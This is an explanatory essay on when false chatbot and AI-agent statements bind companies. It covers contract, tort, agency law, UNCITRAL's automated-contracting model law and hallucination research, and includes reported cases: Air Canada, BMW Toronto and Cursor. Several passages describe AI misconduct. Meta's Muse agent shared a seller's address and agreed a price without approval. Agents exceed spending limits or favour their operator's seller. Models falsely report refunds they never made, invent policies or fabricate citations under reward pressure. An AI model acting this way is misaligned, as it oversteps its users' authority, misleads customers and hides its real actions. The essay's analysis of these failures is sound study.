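# How False Outputs of AI Systems Become Binding Commitments

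## Terms, parties and the steps from false answer to obligation

Companies and public bodies use software to answer their customers. A website chatbot may explain the refund rules, quote a price or book an appointment, and newer systems can also issue the refund or place the order. Some of the answers are false. A false commitment is a statement by such a system that the company using it owes or will do something the company never decided to owe or do. Contract law, the law of civil wrongs, consumer protection law and agency law (the rules on when one person can bind another) all bear on whether the company is held to that statement.

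UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission that drafts model statutes on trade, was already dealing with contracts between computers in the 1990s, and a 2005 UN convention expressly recognised automated contracting (UNCITRAL, 2025). The commission's newer *Model Law on Automated Contracting*, adopted in 2024 and published with a guide in 2025, also covers systems whose individual outputs nobody can predict. The UN General Assembly has recommended the text to states, but it has no force until a legislature enacts it, and it deals only with contracts.

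### One false answer, step by step

In an invented case, an online shop accepts returns for thirty days. In early November, a customer considering a coat as a Christmas present asks the shop's chatbot how long she would have to return it. The chatbot answers ninety days. She buys the coat for £180, but at Christmas it doesn't fit, and on day fifty she asks for a refund. The shop's staff refuse, citing the thirty-day limit.

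The process begins with an *output*, the sentence granting ninety days, which does not bind anyone by itself. The next step is *presentation*, in which the shop displays the sentence on its own site, under its own logo, and the customer has no reason to treat it differently from the returns page that the staff wrote. If she had asked a general assistant such as ChatGPT about the shop's policy, she might have got the same wrong number, but the shop would not have presented it as its own.

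*Reliance* means acting on a statement in the belief that it is true. The customer relied on the answer when she bought the coat, and arguably again when she let day thirty pass without returning it. If she had first asked on day forty, the answer would have been just as false, but her right to return the coat would already have lapsed, so believing the chatbot would have done her little or no harm.

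A court cannot order a chatbot to pay, so the first step is *attribution*, which UNCITRAL defines as linking the output to a person and not to the system itself. UNCITRAL treats liability as a separate question, decided afterwards under other rules. In the coat example, attribution is easy because the shop put the chatbot on its site to answer this sort of question. But a statement attributed to the shop may still have no legal consequences. If the chatbot had said ninety years, that would also be the shop's output, but a customer who must have realized that the shop didn't intend this would have a poor case for holding the shop to it.

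The *legal effect* is how the law treats the statement once it has been attributed to someone. The ninety days may have become a term of the sale, or the sale may stand on its usual terms and the shop may have committed a wrong by giving out careless information. A regulator might treat the answer as misleading to consumers in general, regardless of what happened to this customer, or the answer might have no legal effect at all. The *remedy* depends on the legal effect. A court may order the shop to give the refund, pay a sum of money or stop making the claim.

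After that, the shop will look for someone to share the loss. It may have bought the chatbot from a software firm that pays another firm to use its language model, and the shop may also have insurance. This *division of the loss* depends heavily on contracts the customer has never seen.

Not every dispute involves all of these steps. An order to stop a misleading claim may not require that anyone relied on it, and a shop may refund the £180 to avoid an argument, without anyone deciding whether the law required it.

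### Rule-based chatbots, language models and AI agents

The shop's chatbot could be one of several kinds of software, and the ninety days would have a different origin in each.

A *rule-based chatbot* matches the customer's question to one of a fixed set of conversation flows and returns text that people wrote in advance. If it answers "ninety days", either an employee typed that, perhaps for last year's Christmas promotion, or the program picked the wrong flow. In both cases the sentence is stored in a file that the shop could have checked. UNCITRAL calls such a system deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same output, so every customer who asks in the same words will be told ninety days.

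A *language model* composes each answer anew by predicting text, so nobody can list its possible answers beforehand. It may produce the ninety-day answer only once, and the next customer who asks may well get the correct thirty. UNCITRAL calls this a non-deterministic system, meaning that nobody can predict its output in a particular case, although the output falls within a range of probabilities. One product can combine both kinds of component, for instance by using fixed rules to look up the order number and a language model to write the reply.

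The commission treats "rule-based" as another name for "deterministic", which slightly oversimplifies the difference. An engineer can switch off most of the randomness in a language model so that it gives much the same answer whenever a customer types the same question. But customers word their questions differently, and there are still far too many possible answers for anyone to read. For a shop that wants to know what its chatbot will tell people, repeatability is less useful than having an employee read the text first.

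An *AI agent* is a language model connected to tools that let it take actions, such as refunding, ordering or signing. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) distinguishes agents from plain language models by the human's role. A plain language model takes in and produces text, which has no effect until a person reads it and acts on it. An agent acts, takes in what has changed, and acts again in pursuit of a goal that someone has set. That goal never includes every constraint, because nobody can write them all down in advance. One of the paper's examples is a shopping bot that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43, including taxes and fees.

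If the shop had used an AI agent at its help desk, the agent might have refunded the £180 for the coat to the customer's card on day fifty without involving an employee. The shop would then have to decide whether to try to recover the money, whereas a customer who had only been given an answer would have to make a claim against the shop.

Despite these technical differences, UNCITRAL calls both deterministic and non-deterministic systems "automated systems" and applies the same attribution rules to both. It avoids the word "autonomous" because the word could imply that a system has a will of its own.

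### The parties

The customer deals with the *deployer*, the business or public body that offers the system to the public. The deployer may rely on a *vendor*, which sells it a finished chatbot or agent product, and a *model provider*, which trains the underlying language model and runs it for others. One firm can hold several of these roles. For example, a model provider that uses a chatbot to answer its own subscribers' billing questions is also a deployer. A retailer may also build directly on a provider's model and have no vendor.

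The customer normally has a contract only with the deployer. Earlier UN texts assumed that the contracting parties ran their own systems or had someone run them on their behalf. The 2024 model law more realistically assumes that outside firms operate the systems and that the parties have limited control over the programming. UNCITRAL leaves any claims the deployer may have against those firms to other law. A British business also cannot send a dissatisfied customer to its vendor. The Competition and Markets Authority tells businesses in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) that they are responsible for an AI agent in the same way as for an employee, even if another firm designed or supplied it.

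Some customers now use AI agents of their own. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* describes purchasing features in OpenAI's and Perplexity's chatbots, and an Amazon feature that orders from other merchants on the shopper's behalf. Unlike in the coat example, the unwanted commitment may then fall on the *user* who sends out the agent. Kanchwala's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Acts On Its Own, Shares Seller's Address* reports the account of Matt Robb, who was selling something on Facebook Marketplace. Robb said that Meta's agent Muse gave a buyer his home address, agreed to a price and arranged the pickup, all without his approval. *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man’s house* (Sataua, 2026) discusses the privacy risk. The price raises a separate difficulty, because a buyer who turns up with the agreed sum will think he has a deal.

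A firm that runs an AI agent for users may also have its own interests. Riedl and Desai imagine a user who wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and accepts the $450 offer because the firm has an arrangement with that seller. The user may never learn that the cheaper offer existed.

The word "agent" had a legal meaning before it was applied to AI. A *legal agent* is a person with power to bind another person, the *principal*, as when a department store's buyer signs an order on the store's behalf. Both sides agree to the relationship, and the legal agent owes the principal loyalty and can be made to pay for exceeding their authority. In an example from Riedl and Desai, a principal authorises up to $100 for a delivery and the agent spends $150. If that went beyond the agent's authority, the agent has to cover the other $50. An AI agent does not agree to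 the relationship and has no money to cover the difference. The user is still its principal by analogy, but the user, a firm that supplied the agent, or the merchant has to bear the loss.

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that 49 of the 50 US states have adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as any program or other automated means that someone uses to initiate an action or respond without a person's review. Meeting this definition does not make a program a legal agent. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the definition is broad enough to cover automated restocking systems as well as AI.

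### Four meanings of "binding"

People who say that a chatbot's promise "binds" a company can mean any of four things, and the customer with the coat would get a different result under each.

The strict meaning is contractual. A *contract* is an agreement that the law will enforce, and in the usual analysis it forms when one side accepts the other's offer. If the ninety days became part of the sale, the shop has to take back the coat and return the £180. The customer does not have to show that the false answer left her worse off, because she is claiming what the shop agreed to.

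A company may also owe damages for reliance. These belong to the law of *torts*, civil wrongs for which the injured person can claim money whether or not the parties had an agreement. The relevant tort is usually *negligent misrepresentation*, in which someone carelessly makes a false statement to a person to whom they owe a duty of care, and that person reasonably relies on it and suffers a loss. The damages are meant to put the customer where she would have been without the false statement, so the amount depends on what she would have done if the chatbot had answered correctly. If she would have bought nothing, she has lost £180 less whatever the coat is worth. If this was the only shop with that coat and she would have bought it anyway, she has lost nothing, because the thirty days would still have run out before Christmas. Under a contract for ninety days, she would get her £180 in both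 situations.

Press reports often confuse damages for a false statement with enforcement of a contract. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia, awarded a passenger damages for negligent misrepresentation after a chatbot gave him a false answer about refunds. It did not hold that the airline had contracted to give such refunds. Yet Nover wrote in *Keeping your promises* that a Canadian court was making the airline "honor" what its chatbot had promised. Tom's Guide's *Air Canada tried to claim it wasn't responsible* said the airline was "honoring a refund policy", and the law firm Manatt used the same verb in the headline of its notice, *AI Gone Wild*. The two are easy to confuse here because the tribunal set the damages at the difference between the fares the passenger had paid and the reduced fares, which is roughly what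 he would have received if the airline had kept the chatbot's promise.

A court may instead issue an *injunction*, an order to do something or, more often, to stop doing it. Anyone who disobeys it risks punishment. The shop would have to make sure its chatbot offers nobody else ninety days, but the customer with the coat would get no money from the order. Obeying is harder when the chatbot runs on a language model, because there is no line of text that an employee can simply delete, as there is in a rule-based chatbot.

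Finally, a company may keep a promise without a court order because it would lose more in goodwill by refusing than it would spend by paying. BMW Toronto, a car dealership, did so in 2026. Its chatbot, "Quinn", offered a customer $27,162.79 (Canadian) for his used car, and a sales consultant called moments later to withdraw the offer, according to The Autopian's *BMW dealership honors terrible deal made by its AI chatbot*. The dealership reinstated the offer after the broadcaster CBC got in touch, according to a column in the trade magazine Canadian Auto Dealer, *It's okay to stub your toe* (2026). The Drive titled its report *BMW dealer forced to pay 5000 extra for used X3*, but the pressure came from publicity, not a court. Because the dealership gave way, nobody had to decide whether Quinn's offer had made a contract.

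## How rule-based chatbots and language models come to say false things

To find out why its chatbot said ninety days, the shop in the coat example would check the stored texts and the routes that lead to them if the chatbot was rule-based. If it used a language model, the fault might lie in the documents the software looked up, the wording of the customer's question or the model's training.

### Inside a rule-based chatbot

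Suppose the customer types, "How long do I have to return a coat if it's a Christmas present?" The program starts with *intent matching*, which means assigning the message to one entry on a list that the shop drew up, such as "return period" or "refund status". Simple programs look for keywords, while others use a small statistical classifier trained on example questions. The program then does *slot filling*, which means collecting any details the entry needs, such as the type of item and the country, either from the message or by asking the customer. These details determine which branch of the *flow*, a script for the conversation, the program follows. The program then sends the text stored at the end of that branch, perhaps after inserting a date or an order number from a database.

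*Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026), a paper about a deployed customer-service system, describes a strict version of this design. The software queries the company's internal systems and directly returns whatever answer matches a rule. Because it never composes sentences, it can't make up a policy, but it can still give customers false answers.

The simplest reason a chatbot says something false is that its stored text is wrong or out of date, such as text left over from last year's Christmas promotion. In that case, every part of the program is working as intended.

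The program may also send a question to the wrong flow. For example, the shop might repair broken zips free for ninety days. A customer asks how long she has "if something's not right with the coat". She is thinking of the size, but her words resemble the example questions about repairs, so the program sends her the repair text. An employee who proofreads the stored texts won't catch this, because the sentence about ninety days is true of repairs.

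A condition may also be missing. Suppose the ninety days apply only to members of the shop's loyalty scheme. If the person who built the flow forgot to include a slot for membership, or cut the words "for members" to fit a small chat window, the chatbot offers everyone the members' terms.

The chatbot in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* may have had a fault of this kind. It told a passenger that he could buy a full-fare ticket and claim the bereavement discount afterwards, which the airline did not allow. The tribunal remarked that Air Canada had told it nothing about the nature of the chatbot, so an employee could have written the false statement. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) nevertheless calls the policy "fabricated", as though a language model had made it up.

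If a chatbot gives two thousand people a wrong stored answer in December, the shop has made the same false statement in writing two thousand times. But one edit corrects all future answers, and if the shop keeps logs, it can identify who received the old one.

### From question to answer in a language model

A company that uses a language model for customer support will usually add *retrieval*, in which software looks up documents for the model to base its answer on. The software may search by matching words or by using a numerical measure of similarity in meaning. The system in *Evidence-in-the-Loop* does both and then re-ranks the results. The software puts the best passages into a *prompt*, along with the company's standing instructions, the conversation so far and perhaps some of the customer's records. In the last step, *generation*, the model produces the answer a word or part of a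 word at a time, choosing each from a range of likely continuations. The finished answer is not compared with the passages unless the company adds a separate check.

Retrieval may supply the wrong passage, such as the returns page of the shop's Irish site, which the model will then summarise accurately. A model that decides for itself when to search may not search at all. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi et al., 2026) describes how the firm T-Tech trained a language model to answer questions about a referral programme, in which customers earn bonuses for inviting friends. To discourage early versions from answering without consulting the relevant documents, the engineers gave the model a small reward for looking things up. The share of answers that an automatic judge flagged as faulty fell from 32.5% to 26.7%, but doubling the reward raised it to 30.7%.

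A model may misstate passages even when the right ones are in its prompt. If one page gives everyone thirty days and another gives members ninety, the model may merge them into "thirty days, or ninety with a receipt", which neither page supports. It may also leave out an exception, such as the shop's refusal to take back sale items. T-Tech's quality assessors found answers that confused the person who sent an invitation with the friend who received it, and answers that omitted when the bonus would be paid. *MemComposer* (2026), a paper on memory for AI agents, includes instructions for auditing simulated shop and telephone-company agents, which list a policy stated backwards as a fault.

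A language model may also state a policy that its sources don't contain. The shop's pages may not mention gifts, but many retailers extend their return period over Christmas, so a sentence announcing such an extension is a likely continuation of the conversation. PYMNTS uses the term *confabulation* for filling a gap with something that sounds like a real policy. Training on the replies of human staff can make the problem worse. Stoianov and colleagues checked 8,680 factual claims from T-Tech's human operators and could fully verify only 74.8% of them from the documents and records available to the model. The rest may have been true, since operators can see customer records that the model can't, but a model that learns to imitate those replies also learns to state facts it has no source for.

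The prompt also includes the customer's own messages, so a customer who keeps writing that a colleague promised her ninety days can affect the answer. *PersonaChatBench* (2026) tests this influence with 132 customer-service cases, each with a written policy. A simulated customer plays every case in eight personalities, which differ in how they talk, what they ask for and how they react to a refusal. In a pilot, the customer's behaviour changed the outcome only where the policy allowed for a different one. This suggests that a shop that makes exceptions "at our discretion" is more exposed to pressure than a shop with a flat limit, though the pilot covered only one model. The benchmark kept only cases where the policy allowed for another outcome, so its scores can't show how often pressure overcomes a flat refusal.

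A model may also report an action that never took place, such as writing "I've refunded your £180" when no refund was made. The money moves only if the model sends a valid command to the payment system and the system carries it out, but the model can write the sentence even if the command fails or is never sent. The *MemComposer* audit instructions list related errors to check for, such as telling a customer that an order is "delivered" when it is recorded as "pending", or quoting a refund total that doesn't follow from the prices. They also list refunds and discounts that the policy does not allow, but don't report how often any of these problems occur.

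Once a false statement is in the conversation, the model may build on it. *HalluHard* (2026), a test of longer conversations, counted how many of the false references in a model's first answer came back in later answers. The count was 16 out of 433 for DeepSeek-Reasoner and 34 out of 166 for GPT-5.2. The questions were about research, but a chatbot could repeat a false return period in the same way. A customer who asks "are you sure?" and gets the same number again has more reason to believe it.

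### Why models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give the best-known explanation of why a model with no source for an answer doesn't say so. "Hallucination" is the usual name for a plausible falsehood from a language model. In one example, they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

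The first half of the argument in "Why Language Models Hallucinate" concerns *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. The paper compares producing a sentence with the easier task of judging whether a given sentence is valid. It proves that the error rate in producing sentences is at least about twice the error rate in judging them, minus some correction terms that are often small. A model can learn to judge spelling because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays don't follow patterns it could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training documents occur exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong after pretraining, even if every document is correct. A small shop's return period is more like a birthday than like spelling, because nobody can work it out from the return periods of other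 shops.

Developers then train the model further, partly to reduce such errors. The second half of the argument is that some errors remain because of how developers score their models. Let *p* be the probability that the model's best answer is right. A right answer scores 1 and "I don't know" scores 0.

If a wrong answer also scores 0, the expected score from answering is *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*, which is better than 0 whenever *p* > 0.

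If a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, the expected score is *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*), which is above 0 only when *p* > *t*.

Under the first rule, guessing raises a model's expected score however unsure the model is. Under the second, with *t* at 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so a model that is 80% sure can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 and should say that it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined used the first rule. Developers use such scores to choose between models and training methods, so they favour models that guess. Retrieval doesn't remove the incentive, because a search sometimes finds nothing, and guessing still scores better than admitting ignorance.

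### Objections to the guessing argument

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the explanation. They argue that a transformer, the type of neural network behind these models, must always produce some continuation, and that nothing inside it registers whether the continuation is based on fact. Rewarding "I don't know" would only teach the model to produce that phrase in contexts that resemble its training examples. They conclude that only a check outside the model can eliminate false answers.

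However, "I don't know" is also a continuation, so a model that has to produce text can still give that answer. For a shop, it would be enough if the model did so mostly when it would otherwise have been wrong, and there is some evidence that models do. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) put 4,326 factual questions to four leading models of late 2025 in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version of the argument published in *Nature*. When a wrong answer lost one point, GPT-5 averaged 0.05 points if the question didn't mention the scoring and 0.18 if it did. Abstaining at random would have moved the score towards zero, so GPT-5 must have abstained more often on questions it would have got wrong. But when a wrong answer lost 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering. The models had some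 usable signal of their own uncertainty, but it was far too weak for high stakes.

A milder objection is that scoring can't be the whole cause. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) says scoring amplifies a baseline of errors from other sources, and adds that language models used as graders often mark fluent falsehoods as correct. I think this mostly restates the original argument, since the pretraining half already describes such a baseline. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers of the 2025 paper that makes that argument, also grants that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations".

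It is harder to show that rewards during training lead models to make things up. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) tested this on twelve versions of openly available models, some straight from pretraining and some with further training. The 900 questions asked for legal, scientific and medical sources, and for a third of them no correct source existed. Further training raised the rate of made-up citations from 4.8% to 56.7%. Naboulsi had predicted that if rewards were responsible, the rise would be greatest where the incentive to make up a source was strongest, but it wasn't. The models might instead have learned to follow instructions, including an instruction to supply sources. Naboulsi concludes "possibly, but not proven", and a proof would need an experiment that changes the reward during training.

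T-Tech's engineers trained the same model with different rewards. When they rewarded it only for how much of the human operator's verified content its answers covered, the judge flagged 76.7% of the answers for unsupported statements. When they rewarded it only for making claims supported by the retrieved documents, the judge flagged 24.8%. This is good evidence that rewards can greatly change how often a model makes unsupported statements, although it comes from one model and neither reward was designed to test "I don't know" answers. The better-supported answers were also less useful, addressing what the customer wanted in 61.8% of cases, compared with 86.8% under the other reward.

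Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, but they acknowledge that real users rarely say how confident they want the model to be. Their scoring also treats all errors alike, although a wrong return period can cost a shop far more than a wrong opening hour.

The argument also applies to customer service. Companies often measure a chatbot by the share of conversations it closes without a human. By that measure, handing a customer over to staff scores 0, while a false answer scores 1 if the customer believes it and leaves. In a trial at T-Tech, two versions of the model closed similar shares of conversations, 82.2% and 84.4%, but experts who reviewed the conversations found critical errors in 3.1% of the first version's and 0.9% of the second's. A company that looked only at the closing rate would have missed this difference in errors.

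### How often the answers are false

Older figures are much higher than the best current ones. Naboulsi cites studies that found that 55% of GPT-3.5's citations and 18% of GPT-4's were made up. They also found error rates of 17% to 33% in commercial legal research tools, even though those tools searched a database of cases before answering.

T-Tech's measurements from November 2026 are the most informative recent ones for customer service. The offline test used 500 past conversations in which the company's previous chatbot had failed and a human operator had taken over. Each system wrote one reply per conversation and could answer, ask for clarification, hand over to a human or recognise that the customer wanted to stop. GPT-5.5 then flagged any answer that made an unsupported statement, distorted the evidence or broke one of the company's rules for replies.

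| System | Answers flagged | Cases answered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, no further training | 68.6% | 72.3% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, improved prompt | 58.6% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 17.5% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.5, checking its draft first | 15.8% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, trained on GPT-5.5's examples | 13.6% | 60.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, trained with T-Tech's final reward | 8.6% | 88.9% |

The cases were harder than average, and not every flagged answer was false. For example, telling an invited friend about the inviter's bonus counts as a fault even if the amount is right. The percentages also depend on the judge's standards, so the ranking is more reliable than any single one of them.

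The models made most of the remaining errors even when they had the right text, so poor retrieval was not the main cause. In 207 conversations that depended on the company's documents, the engineers replaced the best system's search results with exactly the right material, and the share of flagged answers went from 8.3% to 8.2%. Giving GPT-5.5 the entire document collection only lowered its share from 17.5% to 17.1%. T-Tech's collection was unusually tidy, though, with twelve files that staff had revised after checking them against thousands of operator claims. A retailer with years of overlapping help pages would probably have more trouble with retrieval.

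T-Tech also compared its trained model with the previous chatbot by randomly assigning live customers to one of the two for eight days, with about 17,500 conversations on each side. The older system was probably rule-based or close to it, since the paper calls it a "procedural bot" and contrasts the new agent with systems that follow manually written flows. Experts who reviewed a sample found at least one error in 25.9% of the older chatbot's conversations and 9.3% of the language model's. Customers who used the language model also came back within 48 hours less often, in 28.9% of cases compared with 34.1%.

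That result seriously weakens the assumption that pre-written answers are safer, but doesn't disprove it. The experts counted faults of service as well as falsehoods, and Stoianov and colleagues give no rate of critical errors for the older chatbot. Many of its errors may have been harmless. For the language model, a separate review of 722 conversation segments found critical errors in 0.7%. At that rate, a company with 100,000 such conversations a month would have about 700 with a critical error.

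When assessors looked for facts that the documents or records didn't support, they found them in 0.6% of the trained model's live answers. This rate differs from the 8.6% reported for the same model because the cases, judges and definitions of an error were different, which is a good reason to distrust any single "hallucination rate" a vendor advertises. All of these figures come from one company, one language and one referral programme, and the people who measured the system had also built it. The model could look things up but couldn't issue a refund or change an account, so the study doesn't show how often an AI agent falsely reports having done so.

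### The device policy that Cursor never had

In April 2025, users of Cursor, an AI coding assistant made by Anysphere, found that switching between computers logged them out. One of them wrote to customer support and got an email from "Sam", a chatbot. According to eWeek, the email described "one device per subscription as a core security feature". Goldman (2025), in *A customer support AI went rogue*, reports that the email called the logouts "expected behavior" under a new login policy, but Anysphere had no such policy.

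The chatbot most likely filled a gap in its information with a typical policy. The logouts were real and apparently had no documented explanation, and many software subscriptions limit the number of devices. The email looked official, and according to Ars Technica's *Company apologizes after AI support agent invents policy that causes user uproar* (2025), the user didn't suspect that Sam was not human. The user posted about it on Reddit, where others took this as confirmation that the policy had changed. Even if the chatbot gave this answer only once, the forum spread it about as widely as a rule-based chatbot would have spread a stored answer.

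Programmers commonly work on several machines, and the company lost business because people believed its chatbot. Some users reported cancelling their subscriptions. Unlike the ninety days in the coat example, the false statement took something away from customers, so they had no promise to enforce.

No court was involved. Michael Truell, one of Anysphere's founders, apologised and wrote on Reddit that the email was an "incorrect response from a front-line AI support bot" and that the company was looking into a bug that logged users out.

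## How statements and acts of a system are attributed to a person

When Michael Truell apologised for the email from "Sam", he treated it as Anysphere's own mistake, although no employee had written it. A company facing a claim has more reason to argue that the statement came from the software and not from the company, or that the software went beyond its instructions. Lawyers have two main theories for dealing with such arguments. On the *tool theory*, a chatbot is equipment, and its output is the act of whoever uses it. On the *agency theory*, a court treats the chatbot like an employee or other legal agent, so its statements bind the company only if it had some form of authority to make them.

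### Authority at the returns desk

Courts developed agency law for people, so the easiest example to follow is a human assistant at the returns desk of the shop that sold the coat. The standard American summary of this law is the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, published by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics. Courts often follow it, although it isn't legislation.

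*Actual authority* is power the principal has actually given. According to Open Casebook's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts*, an agent has it when the agent "reasonably believes", from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants the agent to act that way. If the manager tells the assistant to accept returns for thirty days, an acceptance on day twenty binds the shop. The manager doesn't have to spell everything out, and an assistant told to "look after returns" can assume she may also print receipts. But if a notice in the staff room says only the manager may extend the return period, an assistant who has read it has no actual authority to promise ninety days.

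The customer has never been in the staff room. She sees someone with a badge answering questions behind the returns desk. *Apparent authority* exists when a third party reasonably believes that someone has authority and that belief comes from something the principal said or did. The shop put the assistant at the desk, so her promise of ninety days probably binds it despite the notice. The assistant's own assurances would not be enough, just as a stranger who claims to work there can't bind the shop, however convincing he is.

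DeMott's *Agency Law in Cyberspace* uses *Kidd v. Thomas A. Edison, Inc.* (1917) to show how far this doctrine goes. The Edison company's agent hired singers for recitals that let audiences compare live voices with the company's records. The company had authorised him to offer only payment that depended on each recital's revenue, but he promised unconditional fees, which were normal in the music business. The court held the company to his promise because the singers had no reason to suspect such an unusual limit.

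In *CSX Transportation, Inc. v. Recovery Express, Inc.* (2006), a man used an email address at Recovery Express's domain to buy old railway cars, and his cheque for $115,757.36 bounced. He held no position at Recovery Express, which had only let him use its premises and email. The seller sued the company and lost. The court accepted that the address showed some connection to the company, but reasoned that if an address were enough to establish authority, even the night watchman could bind a company to the same contracts as its president.

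A chatbot on a shop's returns page is much closer to Edison's agent than to the man with the email address, because the shop has given it a particular job and customers can't see the instructions in its prompt. A customer could reasonably believe what it tells her about returns, but not that it has authority to sell her the shop's delivery van.

*Ratification* means accepting an unauthorised act afterwards. Suppose the assistant, without authority, lets the customer exchange the coat on day fifty for a better one if she pays another £40. If the manager learns what happened and keeps the money and the old coat, the law treats the exchange as though the shop had authorised it from the start, and the shop can't later demand the new coat back. A principal normally has to know the main facts before its conduct counts as ratification. So if a hotel's chatbot sells a room at the wrong rate, the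 hotel is more likely to have ratified the sale if it read the transcript before charging the guest that rate than if its payment system took the money before anyone had looked.

### Why a program cannot be a legal agent

The Restatement defines agency as a *fiduciary* relationship, meaning that the agent must put the principal's interests first. The relationship arises when one person (the principal) shows another (the agent) that they want the agent to act on their behalf and under their control, and the agent consents. A chatbot cannot consent or owe anyone a duty, and it is not a person, which here means something that can hold rights and incur obligations.

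A chatbot cannot be a legal agent, however well it answers questions, because it lacks legal personality, which only a change in the law could give it. DeMott, who led the drafting of the Restatement, explains that a minor with minimal physical and mental ability can be an agent, and can bind an adult principal to a contract that would not bind the minor personally. A corporation can also be an agent, although it has no mind of its own.

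DeMott therefore adopts the tool theory, which treats a program that makes deals as an instrument of the person using it, like a typewriter, a calculator or a fax machine. If the program malfunctions in a way that neither its designer nor its user expected, the consequences under agency law are the same as for any other faulty equipment. The official commentary on the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act also describes an "electronic agent" as a machine and a tool.

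Malfunctions mark an important difference from the rules for employees. An employer is liable for torts that employees commit within the scope of their employment, but not for those committed on a "frolic". If a shop's delivery driver takes the van to the races and injures someone on the way, the shop may escape liability. DeMott rejects the comparison of a malfunctioning program to such an employee, so a shop could not argue that its chatbot was on a frolic when it announced a new returns policy.

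DeMott's article dates from a time when an "electronic agent" was a program working within fixed constraints. The typewriter comparison still applies to the question of who is responsible for a language model's output, because a shop that lets a model word its replies has chosen to use it. The comparison is poor in one respect, because a typist chooses every word.

### When an act falls outside the instructions

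The two theories usually lead to the same result for the promise of ninety days. The same is true if the shop tells an AI agent at its help desk to approve refunds of no more than £50, and the agent promises the customer £180. On the tool theory, the shop has made the promise. On the agency theory, the agent had no actual authority to make it, but had apparent authority because the customer could reasonably believe that a help desk could refund the price of a coat.

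If the agent instead promises her free clothes for life, the shop will probably not be held to the promise under either theory. On the agency theory, the AI agent had neither actual nor apparent authority, so the promise was never the shop's. On the tool theory, the shop did make the promise and has to rely on the rules of contract law that protect a party against obvious mistakes. The choice of theory can affect who has to prove what, because in general someone who relies on an agent's authority has to prove it, whereas a party that wants to escape a contract because of a mistake has to prove the mistake.

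The results differ more sharply when an AI agent shops for a consumer. Suppose a man tells his agent to spend at most £100 on a jacket, and it orders one for £160 from a seller who has never dealt with him and doesn't know about the limit. On the tool theory, the man has ordered a jacket for £160. On the agency theory, the agent had no actual authority to spend that much, and the seller can't claim apparent authority without pointing to something the man himself did. The seller may be unable to do that if the order looked like any other order from a web browser.

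A human agent who wrongly claimed to have authority would have to compensate the seller. Software can't pay compensation, so under a strict agency theory the loss would stay with the seller, who had no means of preventing it. The seller might reply that the man vouched for the software by giving it his account and card details. A court would have to decide whether handing over those details signalled that the software had authority to act for him, as giving someone a job at the returns desk would, or signalled no more than giving someone an email address does.

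The tool theory deals with this case better. The man chose the agent and set the limit, and he could have used an agent whose payment system enforced that limit. But the theory doesn't settle whose tool the agent is. The man gave the order, while an AI company runs the software and may have a commercial interest in what the agent buys.

### Article 7 of the UN model law

The 2024 UN *Model Law on Automated Contracting* also starts from the tool theory. UNCITRAL's guide describes automated systems as tools without legal personality. Article 7 then gives a rule, applied in a fixed order, for identifying the person to whom an action is attributed.

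Under Article 7, any procedure for attribution that the parties have agreed on takes priority. Two wholesalers might agree, for example, that an automated order counts as the buyer's only if it carries a particular digital key. The procedure can also be set by the rules of a platform that both sides have joined, and it covers actions taken while the contract is still being formed, such as bids. A marketplace's rules could attribute every order from an account to the account holder, subject to any consumer law that the parties can't contract out of.

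Without such an agreement, Article 7 attributes the action to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". The words "for that purpose" are important because both the customer and the shop use the chatbot in the everyday sense, she to ask a question and the shop to state its terms. According to the guide, the rule is meant to identify the person with the strongest link to the action, judged objectively and in light of all the circumstances. The guide lists five factors that may be relevant, and the following table applies them to two cases.

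| Factor | The shop's returns chatbot | A consumer's shopping agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who deploys the system | The shop | The consumer sends it out, but an AI company supplies and runs it |
| Who controls its operating parameters and the action | The shop chooses the instructions and documents; the model provider controls the model | The consumer sets the goal and budget; the AI company controls most of the rest |
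| Who benefits from the action | The shop, if it makes a sale | The consumer, and also the AI company if the seller pays it |
| Nature and purpose of the contract | A sale of the shop's own goods | A purchase for the consumer |
| Trade usages and the parties' earlier practices | Shops commonly answer for what their staff tell customers | Few settled practices so far |

The factors clearly favour attributing the chatbot's answer to the shop. They are more mixed for the shopping agent, and the guide doesn't rank them. The purpose of the contract probably makes the purchase the consumer's, since the consumer wanted the goods and will own them. The purchase can still be the consumer's even if the AI company steered the agent towards an expensive seller.

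The user doesn't need to know about the individual operations of the system. Article 7 also provides that an unexpected outcome is not, by itself, a reason to deny attribution, so the shop could not deny that the ninety-day answer was attributable to it merely because nobody there had foreseen it. Other rules, including the model law's optional article on unexpected actions, determine whether the customer can rely on that answer and whether the shop is liable.

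Article 7 doesn't displace agency law. If a department store's human buyer uses an AI agent to order stock, Article 7 can attribute the order to the buyer, and agency law then determines whether the buyer has bound the store.

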